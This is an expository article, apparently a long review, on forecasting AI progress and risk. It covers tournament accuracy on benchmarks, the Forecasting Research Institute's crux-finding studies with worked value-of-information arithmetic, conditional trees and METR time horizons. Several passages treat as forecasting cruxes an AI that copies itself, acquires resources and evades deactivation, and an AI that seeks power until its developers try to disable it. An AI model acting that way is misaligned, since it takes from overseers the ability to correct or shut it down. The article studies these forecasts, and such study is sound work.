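The mix of questions also makes the overall score weak evidence of who understands a fast-moving field. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a forecaster could do well by expecting little to change. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The medians of participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the medians did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

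Forecasts can overlap and still differ by two or three to one in the probability they gave to what happened. The MATH figures illustrate this if we assume that each group's forecast was a bell curve of the same width, and that 9.3% for superforecasters and 21.4% for experts were the chances of a score at least as high as the real one. The centers of the curves would then be only about half a standard deviation apart, and the curves would share about 79% of their area. A score halfway between the centers would have favored neither group. The real score was well above both centers, and the superforecasters' curve had less than half as much area at or above that score as the experts' curve.

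So two groups can agree about most of the scores they consider plausible but disagree about the extremes, and fast progress led to an extreme score. The separate AI results all reflect the same burst of progress, so it is unclear how much evidence they provide together.

The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each quarter's median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

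So the results on the 38 questions don't support either the worried or the unworried. They also don't show that skill at forecasting AI is unrelated to views about AI risk, because most of the accuracy score came from other subjects and the participants differed little in accuracy. No one knows how well skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on this.

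### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

The benchmark results suggest that the domain experts were better at forecasting benchmarks. They support the experts' AGI dates only if the same understanding produced both forecasts. Suppose someone trusted the two groups equally in 2022 and averaged their probabilities of AGI by 2050, 46% for the experts and 20.5% for the superforecasters, to get 33%. If skill on MATH carried over completely to AGI forecasts, the ratio of 2.3 would raise this person's trust in the experts to 70% and their probability of AGI by 2050 to 38%. If they thought there was only a 50% chance that the skill carried over at all, their probability would be about 36%.

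There are good reasons to discount this evidence. An AI researcher who had read the latest papers in 2022 would know better than a generalist what the next models could do, even if neither had any idea how far away AGI was. A superforecaster could also admit to having misjudged MATH and still believe that AGI needs a breakthrough that high scores do not bring closer. One team made a similar distinction in its rationale, noting that AI had progressed faster than many experts predicted but that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI".

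The climate forecasts give another reason for caution. AI and climate specialists both expected faster technical progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists turned out to be more accurate than the superforecasters, and the climate specialists less accurate. These were different people, so the climate result does not refute the AI result. But if experts generally expect a lot from their own field, they will look insightful whenever that field happens to do well.

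The results do weaken one argument for long timelines. Several teams defended later dates by pointing out that AI experts had a record of being too optimistic. On these four questions the experts were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters even more so. Anyone who held a long timeline because they discounted the experts' optimism should shorten it somewhat, but the results give less reason to change a timeline based on the need for a breakthrough.

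The next group of questions, due to resolve in 2030, is more directly about AGI. One is the date of the first "advanced AI" system that meets all four criteria. The superforecasters' 90% range was 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2029 to 2097. A system that qualified before 2029 would fall outside both ranges, and one that qualified between 2029 and 2035 would fall outside only the superforecasters'.

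## The 2023 search for questions that would settle the dispute

The 2022 tournament left open whether better questions could have separated people who worry about AI from people who do not. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to look for such questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported in March 2024 that for a typical pair of opponents, the answer to the best question would remove only about 5% of their disagreement on average.

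The dispute was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project counted both human extinction and a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophes. Although the dispute was not about when AGI would arrive, many of the proposed questions concerned AI capabilities, and the project's method for measuring how far a question divides people works for any dispute, including the one about timelines.

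### Eight weeks of debate

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The large gap between the groups resulted from how the organizers chose them, so it is not evidence of how common either view is.

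Participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent for a video call every two weeks, where each summarized the other's position and proposed cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, from which the organizers wrote 33 questions for forecasts taking about ten minutes each and four for forecasts taking about an hour each. All but one of these resolve by 2030.

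For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe given a "yes". The organizers used these answers and each participant's current forecast of catastrophe to calculate the chance of catastrophe given a "no".

Forecasts changed little over the eight weeks. The median skeptic's probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public reacted to AI that spring rather than to anything a skeptic had told them. Karger and colleagues had seen similarly little movement in the tournament, which critics had blamed on shallow engagement. That explanation fits the follow-up less well, because by the end each side could summarize the other's arguments accurately.

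### Value of information

To rank the questions, the organizers needed a measure of how much a person should expect to learn from an answer. They called it the value of information (VOI). Write U for the event in dispute, here an AI catastrophe by 2100, and C for a "yes" to the crux. Then

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

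KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. KL(p, q) is how much higher someone scores on average by forecasting p instead of q when p is right. VOI is therefore how much a person expects their score on U to improve from learning the answer to C. It equals the mutual information between C and U, calculated with base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the published figures.

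Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%, and if not, she would lower it to 15.7%. Her VOI is

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

The most informative question possible is whether the catastrophe will happen. Its VOI for Alice would be 0.217, her total uncertainty (the entropy of a 20% forecast). The answer about self-copying therefore removes about 2% of her uncertainty.

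Although the question would move her forecast by 5.6 percentage points on average, she would be quite unsure after either answer. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favor of catastrophe, and a "no" has one of about 1.3 against it. By the project's standards it was still a good question, about as informative as the ones the concerned group ranked highest.

A question can also have no value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data and code behind the study, includes the case of Eve, a skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and that a security breach would kill or injure a hundred people. The question's value of information (VOI) was zero for her because she would stay at 3% whatever happened.

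The measure weights each update by its probability, so an event that would change forecasts a lot can still score low if it is unlikely. If evaluators found AI with the dangerous abilities in Alice's example, the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, and so expected to learn little from the question. The organizers called such events "red flags" and ranked them separately.

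### Value of discrimination

A question may teach two people a great deal without bringing them closer together. The organizers therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), for the change two people should expect in their disagreement. Adding the divergence in both directions gives the disagreement between forecasts a and b:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD is then the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the answer:

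VOD = D now − [p × D if yes + (1 − p) × D if no]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Once they know the answer, the pair should expect to disagree less if VOD is positive (a convergent crux) and more if it is negative (a divergent crux).

The best convergent question was whether METR, then known as ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The organizers calculated the question's VOD for each of the 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The pair with the median VOD was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both aliases).

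| | Blake's risk forecast | Yael's risk forecast | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which makes the compromise 22.17%. The average disagreement after the answer is 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% less than the 0.493 before it. Rosenberg and colleagues applied this percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and reported a reduction of 1.22 points. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives a slightly smaller reduction of about 1.0 point.

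A "yes" would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. A "no", which is likelier, would bring them closer because Yael would worry less.

### Why the two sides must disagree about the crux

How much the gap between Blake and Yael should narrow on average depends on whose probability of a "yes" from the evaluators is used. Weighted by Yael's 31.5%, Yael's later forecasts must average 22.9%, by the rule Yudkowsky named conservation of expected evidence. The average gap stays at 22.7 points if that probability replaces the compromise, but falls by 1.8 points with Blake's 15%, which gives more weight to a "no".

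The same arithmetic holds for any two people with coherent forecasts. If they give a crux the same probability, each expects their forecast of the disputed outcome to stay the same on average after learning the answer. The average gap between them therefore cannot shrink, and it will grow if one of the answers would reverse which of them has the higher forecast. The logarithmic measure D cannot shrink on average either. So a question cannot be a convergent crux for two people who make the same near-term forecast on it, however much each would learn from the answer.

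People can expect to agree more by 2030 only if they now disagree about what will happen by then, so the overlap between their near-term forecasts limits how much they can expect to converge. To illustrate a nearly perfect crux, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both consider extinction very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Learning whether that growth occurred would remove over 99% of their disagreement, but only because the first person gives it a 1% chance and the second 44%.

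Some real pairs came closer to this than Blake and Yael did. Flint, a skeptic, put the chance of a "yes" on the dangerous-capabilities question at 1%, while Riley, who was concerned, put it at 55%. Learning the answer would remove 23% of their disagreement on average.

### Where the forecasts overlapped

The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the questions. The last column is the share of the median pair's disagreement that the answer would remove, and a minus sign means the answer would add to it. Each median can come from a different person, so the figures in a row do not form one coherent set of beliefs.

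| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned | Chance of "yes": skeptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Skeptics' risk if yes / no | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | −1.01% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% | −1.64% |
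| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.09% |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −0.03% |
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.78% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 5.35% |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.06% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 1.43% |
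| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.39% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −10.33% |

On the first two questions, the skeptics expected slightly more from AI than the concerned participants did. If an AI solves one of the mathematical problems, the result will favor the skeptics' forecasts by 2 to 1, even though many people would see it as vindicating those who take AI most seriously. Participants would also have learned little about the risk of catastrophe from either answer. The answer to the coding question would remove about 0.5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and none of the median skeptic's.

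The question about economic growth had no value of information for the median participant in either group. Some participants pointed out that US growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s, so a repeat would not surprise them much. Others saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk. The question's wording may be at fault, because growth could reach the threshold without extraordinary AI, so reaching it would be only weak evidence of such AI.

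Compulsory testing shows that a crux can divide the two groups without helping to settle their dispute about risk. One group gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing, and the other gave 10%. The outcome will therefore be strong evidence about which group forecasts policy better, favoring the first by 8 to 1 if the US requires testing. But neither group's median participant thought the requirement would change the risk, so the gap between their risk estimates would remain the same.

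The groups disagreed about the dangerous-capabilities question, putting the chance of a "yes" at 25% and 1%, but nearly all the skeptics agreed that a "yes" would be bad news. It was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting a quick version with slightly different wording.

Concerned participants disagreed more about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would shorten timelines and bring danger closer, while others thought it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time. James, a skeptic, noted that a model might have the abilities only in a very weak form. A commenter below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought one of the criteria could be much harder to meet than the others for models built to run on specialized servers, and would take a team of human engineers. Two people could agree about what AI had done by 2030 and still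 disagree about whether the question should resolve "yes".

### Questions that would widen the gap

The most divergent question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In the median pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and would lower that estimate to 15% if the researchers said this, or raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.0000001% and would not change her estimate either way.

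Riley gave a "yes" a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, and the compromise probability was just under 5%. A "no" is therefore likelier under the compromise than Riley thinks it is. Because a "no" would leave Riley more worried, the pair's disagreement grows by 10.33% on average. The dangerous-capabilities question has the opposite effect for Yael, who also thinks a "yes" is likelier than the compromise probability implies but would be reassured by a "no".

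Policy questions tended to increase the expected disagreement for the same reason. The concerned group gave a 65% chance that the US would be carrying out at least four of twelve policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, while the skeptics gave 15%. All the concerned participants would have been less worried if this happened, so the median pair should expect their disagreement to grow by about 7%.

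For both groups, the 2030 question with the highest value of information was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Learning whether superforecasters had become more worried would remove about 1.15% of the median skeptic's uncertainty, while learning the same about alignment researchers would remove none. For the concerned group, the figures were 2.43% for the researchers and 0.43% for the superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only if something persuasive had happened, and were not planning simply to copy them. The question is of little use to an outsider who wants to know what would persuade them.

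The two groups also differed on which other questions were most informative. Skeptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or AI seizing power in practice, while concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research and the risk of war between major powers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader commented on the institute's summary that this might come from the positions themselves rather than from temperament, since someone who predicts a break with all precedent has to argue from theory, while someone who expects no break can point to history. If so, the two sides would keep asking for different evidence even if they reasoned equally well.

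### Why no question did better

The skeptics' low initial forecasts limited how much any question could be expected to change their views. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast above 1%, because their average later forecast would then exceed 0.1%. Even a perfect oracle would have a VOI of only 0.0034 for this person, about one-seventieth of the 0.244 it would have for someone at 25%, because the person at 0.1% has less uncertainty to resolve.

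For that reason, Rosenberg and colleagues also compared each participant's best question with the oracle. The best question removed a median of 5.3% of the uncertainty for concerned participants and 9.5% for skeptics. These shares may be too high, because picking the best of more than thirty rough estimates for each person tends to select ones that are too high by chance.

The skeptics expected to learn almost nothing from the dangerous-capabilities question because they were almost sure the answer would be "no". If the concerned group's probabilities for that question are right, the median skeptic's expected gain from the answer is about 120 times the gain calculated from the skeptics' own probabilities.

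The short time frame is another obstacle, because seven years of evidence can resolve only part of a dispute about the period to 2100. Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. If asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while an unworried one may imagine a glitch that barely meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react the same way to the same real event.

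The organizers allowed that they might have missed better questions, and invited readers to find some. But they doubted that any single question could do much to narrow the gap between people who disagreed so widely, arguing that if one existed, those people would already disagree less. This does not always follow, since the organizers' own imaginary pair disagreed widely and had an almost perfect crux. The argument is more plausible for disputes with many separate causes, where each question addresses only one of them.

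### How far to trust the rankings

With 11 people in each group, one or two participants could change a median. The organizers tested this by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same participants. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but much of the order among the rest was noise, as was a large part of the skeptics' ranking.

Conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk to 37% if this happened. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The estimated chance of a "yes" on the dangerous-capabilities question also fell, from 40% in the quick version to 25% in the longer one.

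People may not update as they say they will. Concerned participants often expected policy changes to have little effect on their forecasts, yet several lowered them during the project because governments had begun to pay attention.

The organizers also did not ask what participants would believe if several questions resolved the same way. Two cruxes that each remove 5% of a disagreement might together remove nearly 10%, or little more than 5% if both reflect the same underlying progress. So the finding that no single question removed much of the disagreement does not show how much the whole set could remove. The institute's later work on conditional trees tried to find better questions by asking experts to build on one another's scenarios.

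Rosenberg and Karger (2025) published an article on the subject, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle mentions only the limits of adversarial collaboration, while the 2024 report's subtitle mentioned both the potential and the pitfalls.

### From catastrophe to timelines

The two groups gave nearly the same probability that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, with a median of 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. The term meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists, which is close to what many people mean by AGI. But a forecast for 2100 gives little information about timelines within the century, because one person at 90% could expect powerful AI in 2035 and another in 2080.

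The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people after AI had mastered most of them, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without coming into wide use, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The groups could therefore differ by four centuries on when AI would become dominant but by much less on when AGI would arrive.

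Even the disagreement about harm was partly about when it would happen. The project asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population or making most people's lives miserable. The median concerned participant gave these a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the median skeptic gave them 30%. For the period before 2100, the concerned median was 35% and the skeptic median was 7.6%.

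The project's ranking of questions does not apply to AGI dates, because a question can help forecast AGI without helping forecast catastrophe. A solution to the alignment problem would cut the concerned group's forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but might leave their timelines unchanged. Economic growth is the opposite case. The one question that ran beyond 2030 asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by at least 15% in some year up to 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the skeptics 2%, and every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's.

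Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no effect. The growth would be much less ambiguous as evidence about timelines. Xander, one of the concerned participants, thought it would mean that AGI had arrived. But the question cannot resolve to "no" before 2070.

The skeptics' extreme starting point matters less for timelines, since many people give substantial weight to both short and long ones. Someone at even odds between the two is very uncertain, but the hypothetical benchmark from the start of this discussion would remove only about 3% of that uncertainty, because both camps expected an AI to pass it and their predictions overlapped. That is close to what the project's best questions achieved, even though this example involves no extreme forecasts.

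### What can resolve before 2030

The institute does not seem to have published interim resolutions, so none of the 2030 questions is officially settled. A single event could settle some of them early. The mathematics question needs only one solution, but a panel must agree that an AI supplied its key steps, so a company's announcement would not be enough. Another question is whether an AI system that cost at least $10 million will seek power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative, and its developers will then try to disable it. The concerned group gave this 30% and the skeptics 5%, so a "yes" would favor the concerned group as forecasters by 6 to 1.

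Other questions cannot be resolved yet. Average growth from 2023 to 2030 depends on years that have not happened, and the questions about public opinion require polls in January 2030. Early resolutions will mostly be "yes", because an event that has not occurred can still occur until its deadline. Scores calculated before 2030 will therefore tend to favor whichever group expected more to happen.

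This problem affects the dangerous-capabilities question most. Blake and Yael should expect to move closer to agreement mainly through a "no", which cannot become final until the end of 2030. Someone who expects AGI before then would get that reassuring answer only after their forecast had failed.

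## Conditional trees: asking experts for more informative questions

The best questions of the 2023 project removed little of anyone's uncertainty about AI catastrophe, but perhaps the participants had not thought of better ones. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic search that the Forecasting Research Institute also ran, between May 2022 and October 2023. The researchers interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk, and turned the answers into forecasting questions. The questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms, but each removed only about 1% of the raters' uncertainty.

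That uncertainty was about whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000. The study did not measure how informative the questions would be about when AGI will arrive.

### From an interview to a forecasting question

A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events, each of which changes the probability of a final outcome. To build one, an interviewee first gave their probability of extinction and described the main forces they thought would raise or lower it. The interviewer then asked for an event that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely.

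The interviewee listed several events, chose the best one or joined some of them with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction supposing the chosen event or combination had happened. They then did the same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, looking for stronger signs of danger each time. The interview began with the final outcome but then worked forward from the earliest date. McCaslin and colleagues thought working back from the latest date would probably produce different answers, but did not know whether those answers would be better.

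One interviewee's tree began with AI locking many people out of some important part of administrative life by 2030, without an adequate response. By 2050, AI systems controlling physical things would have killed people, again without an adequate response. By 2070, there would be no aligned AGI, meaning AGI that reliably does what people intend.

Staff at the institute turned such ideas into questions with definite answers. They considered several versions of each, looked for ways a version could resolve misleadingly, and adjusted thresholds that made one answer too likely. For the 2030 event, they wrote five conditions, any of which would be enough for a "yes". One is that AI systems block at least 1% of a country's people from accessing a substantial part of their money for a year. Another is that AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from voting in a national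 election. The staff left out the interviewee's condition about an inadequate response.

This process produced 75 questions, though the staff never finished writing some of them. The institute used a quick round of ratings, at about a minute per question, to help choose which to study further. Thirteen went into longer surveys, in which raters spent about 20 minutes on each question.

### Scores against popular questions

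The institute compared these 13 questions with ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Seven or eight superforecasters rated each question, so the experts who had supplied most of the 13 did not rate their own work in this comparison. The superforecasters had all taken part in the 2023 project and put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% or less. A separate group of 11 experts, who were more worried about AI, rated some of the questions, with four to six rating each one.

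The scores use the 2023 project's value of information, expressed as a share of the rater's total uncertainty about extinction.

| Question | Resolves by | Source | Uncertainty removed: superforecasters | Uncertainty removed: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is inadequate | 2050 | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or similar | 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
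| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a long Turing test | 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI outscores graduate students in a two-hour exam | 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
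| AI handles a large share of companies' purchasing | 2030 | Interview | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster | 2029 | Platform | 0.00% | Not asked |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions averaged 1.2% and the platform questions about 0.1%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Interview questions resolving later scored eleven times as high as their platform counterparts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

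Popular questions are an easy standard to beat because people choose them out of interest in the subject. One of the ten was whether AI would be able to make a full-length film. The institute had also picked most of the interview questions because they had done well in the quick ratings. As a check, it included two chosen at random from those that had done badly. These two averaged 0.14%, about the same as the platform questions, so discarding weak questions may have mattered as much as interviewing experts.

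The experts' ratings are less favorable to the method. They saw 11 interview questions, and the platform question about a two-hour exam outscored nine of them. But they rated only two platform questions, so their ratings do not test the ninefold difference again.

Each of the three questions from the tree described above ranked first with at least one group. Among the 2030 questions, the question about people being locked out ranked first for both groups. For later dates, the question about deaths ranked first with the superforecasters, and the question about aligned AGI ranked first with the experts. With so many interviewees and so few raters, this could be luck, but it could also mean that the choice of interviewee matters a great deal.

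### A good question and a poor one

The lockout question owes most of its score to one superforecaster, who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of a lockout at 0.5%. If a lockout happened, this person would raise the extinction forecast a hundredfold, to 10%. The forecast after a "no" follows from these figures:

(0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% ≈ 0.05%

This person therefore placed half of the extinction risk in futures where a lockout happens by 2030. Learning the answer would remove 25% of their uncertainty on average, which is very large by the standards of these studies. But about nine-tenths of that value comes from a "yes", which they gave only a 1 in 200 chance. They would almost certainly see a "no" and lower their forecast from 0.1% to 0.05%.

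The other seven superforecasters thought a lockout was much more likely, at 18% on average, but would barely change their forecasts if it happened. This may be because the question could also resolve "yes" if a government automated its own blacklists, without any AI escaping human control. Without the one enthusiastic rater, the question's score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the 2030 interview questions' advantage over the platform questions would fall from nine times to about six times.

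The poorly ranked question about purchasing has the opposite strengths. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, a senior executive at a large company stated that AI performs at least 40% of its purchasing autonomously. The superforecasters gave this a 35% chance, so they were far from sure of the answer, but it would hardly change their view of extinction. The experts gave it 54%, and a "yes" would make them 1.6 times as worried on average. Among the 2030 questions, it ranked last with the superforecasters and second with the experts.

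The answer to a question can therefore be very uncertain and still provide almost no information about the outcome of interest. This matters for attempts to generate questions with language models, which McCaslin and colleagues hoped would reduce the labor of their method. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for generating subquestions with "high entropy", meaning that the answer should not be nearly certain. Used alone, that criterion would keep the purchasing question and, on the enthusiastic rater's figures, reject the lockout question. The prompt also requires subquestions to help the final forecast, which is harder to check because it depends on how a forecaster would respond to each answer.

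Raters may also disagree about whether an event is good or bad news. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader asked why a lockout should make experts more worried, since it might prompt governments to act. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful response. It added that the concerned group in 2023, which overlapped substantially with these experts, had expected escalating AI disasters to lower the risk. The condition the staff dropped from the lockout question would have made a "yes" less ambiguous.

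### How much later questions help

Questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 removed 5.9% of the experts' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues considered this gap real (p = 0.043). The difference comes mainly from the two interview questions for 2070, which averaged about 12%, while the three for 2050 averaged only 1.5%.

The superforecasters' averages were much closer together, at 1.2% for 2030 and 1.5% for the later dates. Their two 2070 questions averaged less than 0.5%, so later dates did not reliably make their questions more informative.

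The question about aligned AGI shows why the groups differed. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average become 1.5 times as worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI to mean that there was probably no AGI at all. If so, they saw it as evidence of slow progress, whereas the experts saw it as evidence that safety research had failed.

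*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests a way to break such differences down step by step, which *Conditional Trees* does not do. One forecaster could fill in their own probabilities in another's whole model of how events lead to the outcome. Here, that would show whether the groups disagreed mainly about how likely AGI was by 2070 or about how dangerous it would be if it arrived by then.

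### What better questions leave unresolved

Better questions clearly help, but even the superforecasters' top question left about 94% of their uncertainty unresolved, and the average 2030 interview question left nearly 99%. The search produced no near-term questions much better than those from the 2023 project.

Combining questions might be more informative. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four high-scoring questions: the lockout, the deaths, the power-seeking AI, and whether experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94% at the time. It would rise to about 10% if all four questions resolved "yes" and fall to about 0.3% if none did. Even the 10% estimate would be lower than the experts' average, which was already 17%.

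That 0.94% was much higher than the 0.25% the superforecasters had given in the main survey at least seven months earlier. Most of the increase came from one person, who had moved from 1% to 4.2%. The events of those months or thinking through the scenarios had changed this person's forecast more than most of the questions were expected to.

The ratings are also unstable. Across the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' one-minute ratings correlated at only 0.03 with the longer ratings they gave two months later. In the first round, every one of them gave the question about deep learning revenue no value, but it later ranked second among the 2030 questions. The rater who was enthusiastic about the lockout question initially gave answers implying that it would remove 1.8% of their uncertainty, not 25%, although its wording had not changed. For the later questions the correlation was 0.99,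 but one rater's extreme view of the question about deaths may explain much of that.

More raters would help, and the institute opened several of the questions to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) and a similar set on Manifold. The Manifold market on how the answers would change extinction risk, *Conditional on the following events*, has attracted very little trading. A larger sample would still only show how people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues proposed asking the participants again as the questions resolve, beginning in 2030, to see whether their views change as they expected.

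### Using the method for AGI dates

As in the 2023 project, a question that scores low for extinction can still be useful for predicting AGI dates. The superforecasters gave AI a 53% chance of outscoring graduate students in the two-hour exam before 2040, and the experts gave it 60%, but learning the answer would remove only 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

The purchasing question removed almost none of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, but it could be much more informative about timelines. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone who thinks short and long timelines are equally likely gives "yes" a 60% chance if timelines are short and a 30% chance if they are long. The answer would remove about 7% of their uncertainty about timelines.

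But an improbable event like the lockout could not score nearly as high for this person. Someone almost certain that extinction will not happen has little uncertainty, so a rare event can account for much of it. If a person at even odds, who has far more uncertainty, gives an event a 0.5% chance, learning whether it happens can remove at most about 0.5% of that uncertainty on average, even if a "yes" would settle the matter.

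McCaslin and colleagues hoped to interview people with every combination of short or long timelines and high or low estimates of risk. Most of the experts they found thought the risk was high and seemed to have short timelines, although the interviewers did not ask for AGI dates directly. Experts with long timelines therefore probably supplied few of the questions. A search for evidence about AGI dates would need more of these experts, because they know best what would make them expect AGI sooner.

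## METR's time horizons: one data series, several curves

Researchers can repeat a measurement on every new AI model and look for a trend, whereas a forecasting question resolves only once. The best-known trend comes from METR, whose November 2026 report on Anthropic surprised many forecasters. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Horizons have doubled every few months for years, but steady growth, accelerating growth and growth that will soon level off can all fit this record, and they lead to very different AGI dates.

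### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR gives skilled professionals and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate.

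Each model attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a logistic curve to that model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means the probability of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which the right-hand side equals zero.

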